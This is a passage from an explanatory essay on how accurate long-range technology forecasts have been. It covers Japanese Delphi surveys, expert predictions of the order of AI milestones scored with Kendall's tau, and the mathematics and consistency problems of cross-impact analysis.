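| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean the experts got worse. Later surveys had more topics about the wide use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often chose "partly". According to Yokoo, more topics also become fully true as the decades pass, while the roughly 30% that have failed mostly stay failed.

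The verdict "partly true" was sometimes generous. For example, the 1992 survey included a forecast that people would help to balance the earth's heat budget by 2016 through cleaner energy and less waste heat. In 2009 a panel judged that this had already partly happened.

Forecasts about health, life science, safety and the environment came at least partly true most often. A high share of information technology forecasts came fully true. Forecasts about transport and energy did badly.

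When a topic failed, the panels chose a reason from a short list. Technical difficulty was the most common, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. It was the reason there was no HIV vaccine by 2003. Cost was often as important in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, and it held back deep-sea mining, which the experts had expected by 2006. Social obstacles prevented the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, which had been expected by 2009. Sometimes the reason was too little demand, as with electronic newspapers broadcast by satellite or ground transmitters.

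Other forecasts failed because a rival technology did the job first. The 1992 survey predicted that by 2004 almost every country would be linked by ISDN, a way of sending data over digital telephone lines. ISDN never spread that far because other technologies replaced it. Rival technologies accounted for about 30% of the failed communications forecasts in the 1987 and 1992 surveys. Yet the experts were right about much of what people would want from a network. The 1971 survey, for example, included a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels, and direct access to databanks overseas.

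A topic can also fail because it names the wrong way to achieve a goal. Surveys from 1987 to 2005 repeatedly included large amorphous silicon solar cells that would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Nobody had made them practical by 2009, but solar power had become far cheaper, mostly with crystalline silicon cells. The next survey kept the 20% target but no longer specified amorphous silicon.

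The Institute for Future Engineering's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) found almost the same overall rate, with about 70% of topics having come true at least in part, even though 147 of them were topics from 1992 that an earlier panel had already marked as failures. The survey covers 1,596 topics, most of them from the surveys of 1997 and 2001. The institute's researchers looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, asked a network of experts about the unclear cases, and had specialists make the final judgments. The government institute that runs the surveys published its own account in 2023, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*.

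### What the Japanese surveys reveal about order

The panels that checked the first five surveys didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say when a prediction had come true. The 70% therefore measures only whether technologies arrived, and a survey could score 70% with its technologies arriving in almost any order.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the predicted order was better than chance. Yokoo reports that topics the experts expected early came true more often than those they expected late. If the predicted dates had contained no information, early and late topics from the same survey should have come true about equally often. The experts could apparently distinguish, at least roughly, near technologies from those that were distant or would never come, but this doesn't show that they could order two technologies whose predicted dates were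 five years apart.

The experts also seem to have misjudged whole fields. In the 1992 survey, they expected 46 life-science topics to come true only after 2010, but 29 of them had done so at least in part by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many distant topics, but only one or two of those arrived early. Even if the experts had ordered the topics within each field correctly, some life-science topics would probably have come true before energy and space topics ranked ahead of them on a combined list.

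Cloning is the best-known surprise. In the survey published in 1997, the experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would come into practical use in 2015. Shortly after they answered, in February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Dolly was a first demonstration, so her birth didn't strictly refute a forecast about practical use. But few people who expected a demonstration within months would have predicted that practical use was eighteen years away.

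The 1971 survey gave 2000 as the date for a related technique, the cloning of laboratory animals. The date looks close, but in the original Japanese version of the article (2010), Yokoo warns that it should be read as little more than a sign that about half of the experts thought cloning might be possible in the long run. She also blames the method, because reporting the median answer tends to hide the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

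Other forecast dates kept moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancers from spreading by 1993. The 1982 survey gave 1999 in one field and 2003 in another, the 1987 survey gave 2002 and 2005, and the 1992 survey gave 2007 and 2011. In 2009–10 the experts expected a drug by 2023 and general use by 2032. For more than thirty years, the forecasts put the first treatment about 13 to 21 years away. Such dates probably reflect how much people want a technology more than knowledge of when it will come.

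### Right about whether, wrong about when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether events happened close to their predicted dates. They counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 2000, an event predicted for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013, and one predicted for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026.

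According to Kott and Perconti's summary of the study, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this test, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did. The longer forecasts did worse even though they had wider windows. Fye and colleagues set aside forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover the time horizons that matter most for the Singularity.

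The gap between 14% and the 76% for military technology is at least partly due to differences in how the forecasts were tested. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2015 and it arrived in 2003. The forecast counts as a success if the technology only had to arrive by 2020, but as a failure under Fye and colleagues' rule, because the technology came twelve years early and the margin was six years.

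Some forecasters have reported better timing at shorter range. TechCast, a project that asks experts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, reported average errors of one to three years for forecasts ten years ahead. Most errors of that size would fall within a 30% margin. However, TechCast seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption, so the marking may have been generous.

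Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. To forecast the order in which technologies will arrive, a forecaster might therefore ask experts which ones will arrive at all, then use trends, where they exist, to estimate the dates.

Fye and colleagues also found that events came early about as often as they came late. This makes forecasts with wrong dates less likely to get the order right, because only errors in the same direction tend to cancel. However, the study pooled forecasts from many sources, and a single panel's errors might be more consistently early or late.

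Open Philanthropy then paid for Carie Mullins, who had worked on the 2013 study, to follow it up with a study of longer-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 forecasts and test whether accuracy depended on the forecasting method, the time frame or the field. She registered her plan in advance and supplied the forecasts and her verdicts with the report, so others can judge the forecasts for themselves.

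Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. This lets a forecast count as approximately right, but it can also produce odd verdicts. A 1972 forecast in her collection was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as written. But the level reached 380 around 2005, so if the forecast is judged by its date, it was off by only about five years, a small error for a forecast 28 years ahead.

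### Why the track record is hard to judge

Muehlhauser looked for good evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasts about how feasible such forecasting is.

Many long-range technology forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might qualify if wide access means thousands of people, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Another 1964 forecast was that weather forecasts would become reliable, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Removing vague forecasts makes the scoring fairer, but it also changes the sample, since forecasters who write precisely may know the most.

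Forecasters also seldom give probabilities. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a poor result if they were 90% sure of each but a good one if they were 50% sure. Muehlhauser had to infer Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a remark in brackets and the odds on a different list.

A high score means little without a baseline, such as how well an ordinary engineer would have done on the same questions. Some of Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts may have been easy. By 1967 scientists had been building lasers for seven years, large companies were already buying computers, and satellites had relayed television across the Atlantic. Perhaps most informed people would have predicted continued progress in all three. Nobody asked them at the time, so we can't tell how much better Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were than theirs.

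In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, and experts predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. As a rough baseline, coin tosses would get nine right on average, and thirteen or more about one time in twenty. That is modest evidence of skill, though it comes from only 18 questions and very little of it concerns technology.

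Forecasters also often had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that the people who made or funded even the most prominent long-range forecasts he looked at had apparently never checked them. Japan's surveys are a partial exception, since the organisers have repeatedly returned to old topics. But the experts answered anonymously, and none of them was held accountable in 2009 for a bad date given in 1971.

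These objections don't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. Vague wording can hide successes as well as failures, and missing baselines make it hard to prove whether forecasters have skill. Muehlhauser would like to see experiments that compare several methods on precise questions set in advance, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result.

The choice of what to forecast may matter as much as any of this. A forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things, and loses no points on any of the scores for leaving out a technology that later turns out to be important. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon can be in as much trouble as one that expects a weapon that never comes.

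In a conference paper, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched every Japanese survey for topics that mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They found 14 in the 1992 survey, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. One of the 2025 topics was how to respond to a Singularity in which AI surpasses people. A keyword search misses topics that describe the same technology in other words, but the dip matches a period when interest in AI was low. The 2010 survey came out two years before neural networks transformed image recognition and set off the current AI boom. A review that only checks whether the survey's forecasts came true would not count the missing AI topics as an error.

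## Did experts get the order of AI milestones right?

Experts got the order partly right. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when machines would match people at dozens of tasks, and many of those estimates can now be checked. Among nine tasks with fairly clear tests, the researchers ordered about 70% of the checkable pairs correctly. Every reversed pair comes from one of two mistakes, expecting robots to fold laundry too soon or expecting AI to master mathematics decades too late.

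### What researchers predicted in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) took part. The questionnaire asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and when machines would be able to do four whole jobs better and more cheaply than people: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher.

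Some respondents named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A task's median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. For 20 of the 32 tasks, that date was within ten years.

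The predicted order of milestones comes from separate estimates for each task, since nobody was asked which of two tasks would come first. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and only a few dozen people answered about any one task, so the order compares the answers of largely different groups. For example, 27 people estimated when AI would write a bestseller, and 45 estimated when it would succeed in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The median estimates were 33 and 33.8 years away, so the order of those two tasks is almost meaningless.

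Respondents agreed more on the order of milestones than on the dates. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter test than most definitions of AGI. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those from North American universities expected it in 74. Both groups, and the European group, expected machines to take over truck driving and retail sales first, then surgery, then AI research. They differed only on the order of the first two jobs, which the Asian group expected machines to take over at almost the same time.

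### Nine predictions checked

The table gives the 2016 median dates for nine tasks, in the predicted order, with the year of the first clear public success.

| Task | Test | Predicted | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Laundry | Fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not clearly |
| Atari games | Beat professional game testers at every game | 2025 | 2020 |
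| School essay | Write a history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 2023 |
| Truck driving | Do the job better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Not clearly |
| Bestseller | Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* list | 2049 | Not clearly |
| Putnam competition | Do as well as the best human entrants | 2050 | 2025 |
| Surgery | Do the job better and more cheaply than people | 2053 | Not clearly |
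| Research mathematics | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026 |

In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker. A year later DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best human score was 90.

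Some of the other verdicts are less certain. By 2025 robots could fold a basket of mixed clothes, but more slowly than a shop employee. The same year, Aurora began hauling freight with self-driving trucks in Texas, but only on a limited set of routes, which falls well short of the whole job of a truck driver.

Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. It equals the number of pairs of items in the right order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect forecast scores 1, a completely backward one scores −1, and random orders average 0.

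Nine tasks make 36 pairs. The four unmet tasks count as "later than now", so each of them comes after all five of the tasks that AI has done. The six pairs made up of two unmet tasks can't be scored yet. That leaves 30 pairs, of which 21 are in the right order and 9 are reversed:

(21 − 9) / 30 = 0.4

(Strictly, this is a close relative of tau called gamma, because it leaves out the tied pairs.)

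A randomly shuffled list would score at least 0.4 about 12% of the time, so the score is only weak evidence that the researchers could predict the order. Choosing different tasks from the same survey would also change the score.

Experts predicted laundry before Atari games, school essays, the Putnam and research mathematics, but all four came before laundry. They also predicted truck driving and a bestseller before the Putnam and research mathematics, and surgery before research mathematics, but the mathematical tasks came first. Apart from laundry and the two mathematical tasks, the remaining six milestones are in the right order so far.

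The forecasts were further off on mathematics than on physical work. AI passed the two mathematics tests 25 and 33 years early, ahead of truck driving and surgery, which had been expected first. Laundry is the only task on the list that is overdue, and the predicted dates for truck driving and surgery are still ahead, so physical work is less far behind the forecasts than the change in order may suggest.

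AI has done five of the tasks, in exactly the order the researchers predicted, which would happen by chance one time in 120. It did them over seven years, from 2019 to 2026, whereas the researchers had predicted it would take 39 years to get from the first to the fifth.

### How far mathematics moved

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was still 2060 in the 2022 survey, but a year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, it had moved up to 2047.

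The 2023 survey asked 2,778 respondents about 39 tasks. The respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in little more than a decade, instead of around 2050. They still expected it to take much longer to prove publishable theorems or solve the Millennium Prize problems.

Grace and colleagues compared the predicted dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The survey's format may explain part of this. It kept the old tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and respondents could give only future dates, so someone who thought AI had mastered poker in 2019 could not give that date.

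AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey in the series, from December 2024. The median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, so the forecast was about 28 years too late. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

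Experts surveyed in 2025 came closer, though on an easier question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A tenth of the experts put the chance at about 10% or lower, and another tenth put it at 95% or higher.

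Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts closely, did no better. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

Todd then compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would handle, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a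 year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it would fall partway back to the older trend. He had also misread benchmark scores. If a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can hide fast progress.

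Most of the large underestimates of AI progress in his review were on tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### AI came early and climate technology came late

Forecasters made the opposite error about some other technologies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute has since scored the first 38 questions whose answers are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

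| What AI did | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times.

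These errors ran in opposite directions, so a list that mixed AI with climate technology would have been wrong more often than you would expect from either group of forecasts alone. However, two climate technologies are a small sample, and their progress depends heavily on investment and subsidies.

Superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the program. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about humanity's long-term risks, so readers can't use the results to decide whose forecasts for 2050 or 2100 to trust.

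### Why mathematics came before laundry

A common worry about surveys of AI researchers is that optimists are more likely to work in the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. General optimism would have made all the dates too early, so it could explain the laundry forecast but not why the same community predicted mathematics decades too late.

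A better explanation is that mathematical answers are easy to check. When developers train a model on problems with known answers, it can attempt each problem many times while a program marks the results. Training then strengthens the methods that led to correct answers. Proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers, but software such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line. Developers can therefore train a model on a huge number of problems with little human help.

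Poker and Atari games have the same advantage because the program keeps score. A robot that folds laundry has to pick up a real shirt, and each attempt takes time and wears out equipment. Simulation helps, but cloth bends and slips in ways that are hard to simulate accurately.

How easily a program can check an AI's work doesn't explain every milestone. AI could write good history essays by 2023, even though no program can reliably grade them. The available data probably mattered more in this case, since developers could train models on a vast amount of human writing. Robots have no comparable record of hand movements to learn from, so companies have to collect much of that data themselves, often by having people operate the robots.

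But plentiful data isn't always enough. Developers have recorded huge amounts of driving, and truck driving still isn't automated. Driving mistakes can kill people, so a self-driving truck has to handle rare situations that may hardly appear in the data. A bestseller involves no physical work, and there are millions of published novels to learn from, but finding out whether a novel will sell takes months and thousands of readers. (It also depends on publicity, so the absence of an AI bestseller says little about the quality of AI writing.)

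The difficulty of physical work for machines was well known in 2016. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old child. The survey respondents may have relied too much on what people find hard, since almost anyone can fold a shirt but very few people can win the Putnam. This is a guess, because the survey didn't ask respondents to explain each date.

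Some progress may also have been hard to foresee by any method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Making the models larger had not gradually produced this improvement. Someone extrapolating from earlier results would have missed the jump, although researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

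Of the three explanations, easy checking seems the most useful for predicting an order, because a forecaster can apply it in advance. In 2016 someone could have asked how quickly and easily a machine could get feedback on whether it had succeeded at each task. Ranking the tasks this way would have put the Putnam well ahead of surgery and probably ahead of laundry, but it would not have given a date for any of them.

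### How much depends on the wording

The full test for research mathematics required AI to work autonomously and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, but people had posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. If we read the test strictly and count it as unmet, the researchers put 21 of 26 checkable pairs in the right order, and tau rises from 0.4 to 0.62. The laundry test affects their score less. If the only change were that a robot met it in late 2026, tau would be 0.45.

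The surveys also used different tests for arrival. In 2022 and 2023, a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any of them tried. The 2019 survey asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public. A milestone can become feasible years before it is publicly achieved. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players at the computer game StarCraft II, but the survey's test was to beat the best players at least half the time. DeepMind moved on without establishing whether AI could do this, so AI may have been able to pass the test for years.

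Forecasts depend even on the form of the answer. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If every task gets the same mixture of questions, this affects the predicted order less than the dates, because it tends to shift all the dates in the same direction.

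Reports of a survey can also change the meaning of its results. In one of its 2025 surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers criticised it. These are different because a panellist could be sure that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of the others to disagree.

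Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023 the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median probability of a dramatic increase in the pace of progress was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty years. These answers can be consistent because the questions have different deadlines and assumptions, but someone could quote any of the three as the experts' view.

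Of all the changes in wording, asking about occupations instead of tasks had the largest effect on the forecasts. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. A separate group, asked about every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Respondents from Asia put machines that could do every task 30 years away, but machines that could replace AI researchers 109 years away. That order can't be right, because AI research consists of tasks. The gap between tasks and occupations was still about 70 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

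## How do technologies change one another's arrival?

In surveys, AI researchers estimate a date for each milestone separately, but the arrival of one technology can hasten, delay or prevent another's. Since the 1960s, forecasters have tried to account for this by asking experts how each event on a list would change the chances of the others. The answers depend heavily on how the experts interpret the question, and there is still little evidence that this method makes forecasts more accurate.

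### Four effects

One technology can be a prerequisite for another. Nuclear electricity, for example, required a working reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in 1942, and engineers in Idaho first generated electricity with one nine years later. The prerequisite determined the order of these events but not the time between them. In *Cross-Impact Method*, the American forecaster Theodore Gordon (1994) points out that political and economic events also helped make the first nuclear power possible. A list of technical prerequisites may therefore be incomplete.

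A technology can also speed up research on another without being strictly necessary. In late 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, a device that the British engineer Francis Wenham had invented thirty years earlier. They learned in about two months which shapes gave the most lift, and they flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. They might have managed it by testing one full-size glider after another, but it would probably have taken much longer. (Technology coupling, a tendency for developing one technology to bring another soon after, is a strong form of this effect.)

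Sometimes a rival replaces a technology before it arrives. In the late 1980s the United States was choosing a standard for high-definition television, and the leading candidate was an analogue system from Japan. In 1990 an American company, General Instrument, proposed an all-digital system that could fit a high-definition picture into an ordinary channel. The US regulator adopted a digital standard in 1996, so analogue high-definition broadcasting never arrived there, though it did in Japan, where broadcasters had started earlier. Any date that a forecaster in 1988 gave for its arrival in the United States would have been wrong.

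Technologies can also combine into something new. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that all inventions are combinations of technologies that already exist. The jet engine that Frank Whittle first ran in 1937 combined a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, all of which engineers already used for other purposes. If Arthur is right, each new technology increases the number of possible inventions. An eleventh technology, for example, can be paired with each of the first ten. Most of those pairs will be useless, but forecasters may all miss a useful one.

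### Cross-impact analysis

In 1966 Gordon and his colleague Olaf Helmer asked whether a forecast could account for how future events might affect one another. They began with a card game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would raise the chances of the one they wanted.

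Gordon and a colleague named Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. Schindler (1979), a US Navy lieutenant who reviewed the method in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, gives the formula they used. Written so that a positive impact raises the probability, it is

P′ = P + s × P × (1 − P)

Here P is an event's probability before another event happens, P′ is its probability afterwards, and s is the other event's impact on it, from −1 (strongly discouraging) to 1 (strongly encouraging). The program moved s closer to zero if the other event happened late in the period, because it then had little time to have an effect.

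Another forecaster, Selwyn Enzer, pointed out a drawback of this formula. It can't raise a probability of 20% above 36%, however strong the impact, so it can't represent an unlikely event that becomes likely once some obstacle is gone. Later versions therefore used odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. If another event multiplies those odds by 20, they become 5, which is a probability of 83%.

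In the version that Gordon describes, the analyst chooses the events, usually 10 to 40 of them, and experts estimate the probability that each will happen by a certain year. The experts then answer the same question for every pair: if this event happens, what is the new probability of that one? Gordon gives a sample set of answers for four unnamed events:

| Event | Initial probability | If event 1 happens | If event 2 happens | If event 3 happens | If event 4 happens |
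|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

The computer converts these answers to odds. If event 2 happens, the probability of event 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.60. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the impact of event 2 is to multiply them by 4.5. The computer then picks an event at random, compares its probability with a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the other events.

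If the computer draws event 2 first and it happens, event 1's probability rises to 0.60. If the computer draws event 3 next and it also happens, the computer multiplies event 1's odds by about 0.53, lowering its probability to 0.44. The run ends when the computer has decided whether each of the four events happens. After many runs, each event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

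An event's probability also changes when another event fails to happen. Event 1's initial probability of 0.25 covers futures with and without event 2. The probability that both happen is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, which leaves only 0.01 for event 1 happening alone. If event 2 fails to happen, event 1's probability therefore drops below 2%. An expert who answers 0.60 is treating event 2 as almost a prerequisite for event 1, perhaps without realising it.

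Gordon shows how an analyst might use the results with an example about the chemical industry. Two of the events were that chemists would do much of their research by computer calculation by 2000, and that companies would get declining returns from conventional research. The chance of declining returns was 20%, or 5% if research moved to computers. But when Gordon set the chance of the move to computers to 100% and ran the program again, the chance of declining returns fell only to 13%.

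The random draws almost certainly explain the difference. In about half of the runs, the program determines whether returns will decline before it reaches the move to computers, so the impact comes too late. The result is therefore about halfway between 20% and 5%. All the other results in Gordon's two tests are also about halfway between the initial probability and the experts' answer.

The program chooses the sequence of events at random, even when there is good reason to expect one event years before another. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to forecast an arrival order. Gordon and Hayward had partly dealt with this problem in 1968. They marked some events as necessary predecessors of others, and their program decided those events first.

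### When two answers conflict

An expert's answers have to fit the initial probabilities. Gordon takes two events, n with a probability of 0.50 and m with a probability of 0.60. In 100 imagined futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so they must happen together in at least 10 futures and at most 50. Of the 60 futures with m, between 10 and 50 therefore include n, and the probability of n given m must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. In general, the limits are

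(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative and 1 as the upper limit if the right side is more than 1.

All twelve answers in Gordon's sample table are within these limits, but they contradict one another if they are ordinary conditional probabilities. The chance that events 1 and 2 both happen is the chance of event 2 times the chance of event 1 given event 2, or 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. But it is also the chance of event 1 times the chance of event 2 given event 1, or 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The limits don't reveal this problem because the limits on each answer depend only on the initial probabilities, not on the answer to the reverse question.

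The other five pairs in the table conflict in the same way. For three of them, all involving event 3, the two effects even go in opposite directions. For example, event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, but event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. This is impossible, because if event 3 is more likely when event 1 happens, then event 1 must be more likely when event 3 happens.

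However, such answers can make sense as claims about cause and effect. Dial-up internet access created demand for broadband, but once broadband was available, people had little reason to install dial-up. On this reading, Gordon's 0.60 is the probability of event 1 if event 2 has already happened, and his 0.50 is the probability of event 2 if event 1 has already happened. These probabilities describe histories in which the events occur in different orders, so 0.24 and 0.125 don't need to match.

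Researchers noticed early on that sequence matters. Amara (1972) published a method for "sequence-dependent events" in *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis*, and Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out their misgivings in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*. According to Schindler, Mitchell and Tydeman found that people answering cross-impact questions were often unsure what the questions meant. Many took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first". Enzer and a colleague concluded that conditional probabilities don't apply directly to causal questions.

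The causal reading resolves the contradiction, but the forecaster then needs to know the probable order of the events before working out anything else. If events 1 and 2 are equally likely to be decided first, the chance that both happen is the average of 0.24 and 0.125, or about 0.18. If event 2 comes first nine times out of ten, the chance is about 0.23. The forecaster also loses a way to catch careless answers, because causal impacts allow almost any pair of answers, whereas with ordinary probabilities half of the table follows from the other half and a careless answer shows up as a contradiction.

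### Restoring consistency

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) returned to ordinary probability in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*. They define the cross-impact of two events as the number of times more likely one becomes if the other is known to happen:

C = P(A given B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The right-hand side is the same if A and B swap places, so each pair of events has only one cross-impact. Gordon's figures for events 1 and 2 break this rule, giving 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 in one direction and 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 in the other. An expert would have to choose between the two values. Choosing 2.4 raises the probability of event 2 given event 1 from 0.50 to 0.96, while choosing 1.25 lowers the probability of event 1 given event 2 from 0.60 to about 0.31.

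Salo and colleagues recommend preventing contradictions as experts answer. Before each new question, a computer calculates the lowest and highest answers compatible with all the earlier ones. For example, suppose an expert using Gordon's table has said that events 1 and 3 each have a probability of 0.60 given event 2. Events 1 and 3 must then have some chance of happening together, so the probability of event 1 given event 3 must be at least about 0.11, although the initial probabilities alone would have allowed zero.

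These calculations become difficult when there are many events. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) therefore let experts give inconsistent answers, then use a computer to find a consistent set of probabilities that fits those answers as closely as possible. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary island choosing between nuclear power, renewable energy and energy storage. The answers in this example look reasonable, but the probabilities for the possible combinations of nuclear and renewable power add up to 1.014 instead of 1. They also used the method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces.

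The new cross-impact gains consistency but is less useful for forecasting arrival order, because it gives no information about which event comes first or whether either causes the other. Roponen and Salo give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm, which tend to go off together though neither sets off the other. A forecaster who knows only that two technologies tend to arrive together can't say how a government ban on one would affect the other, because one might cause the other or something else might drive both.

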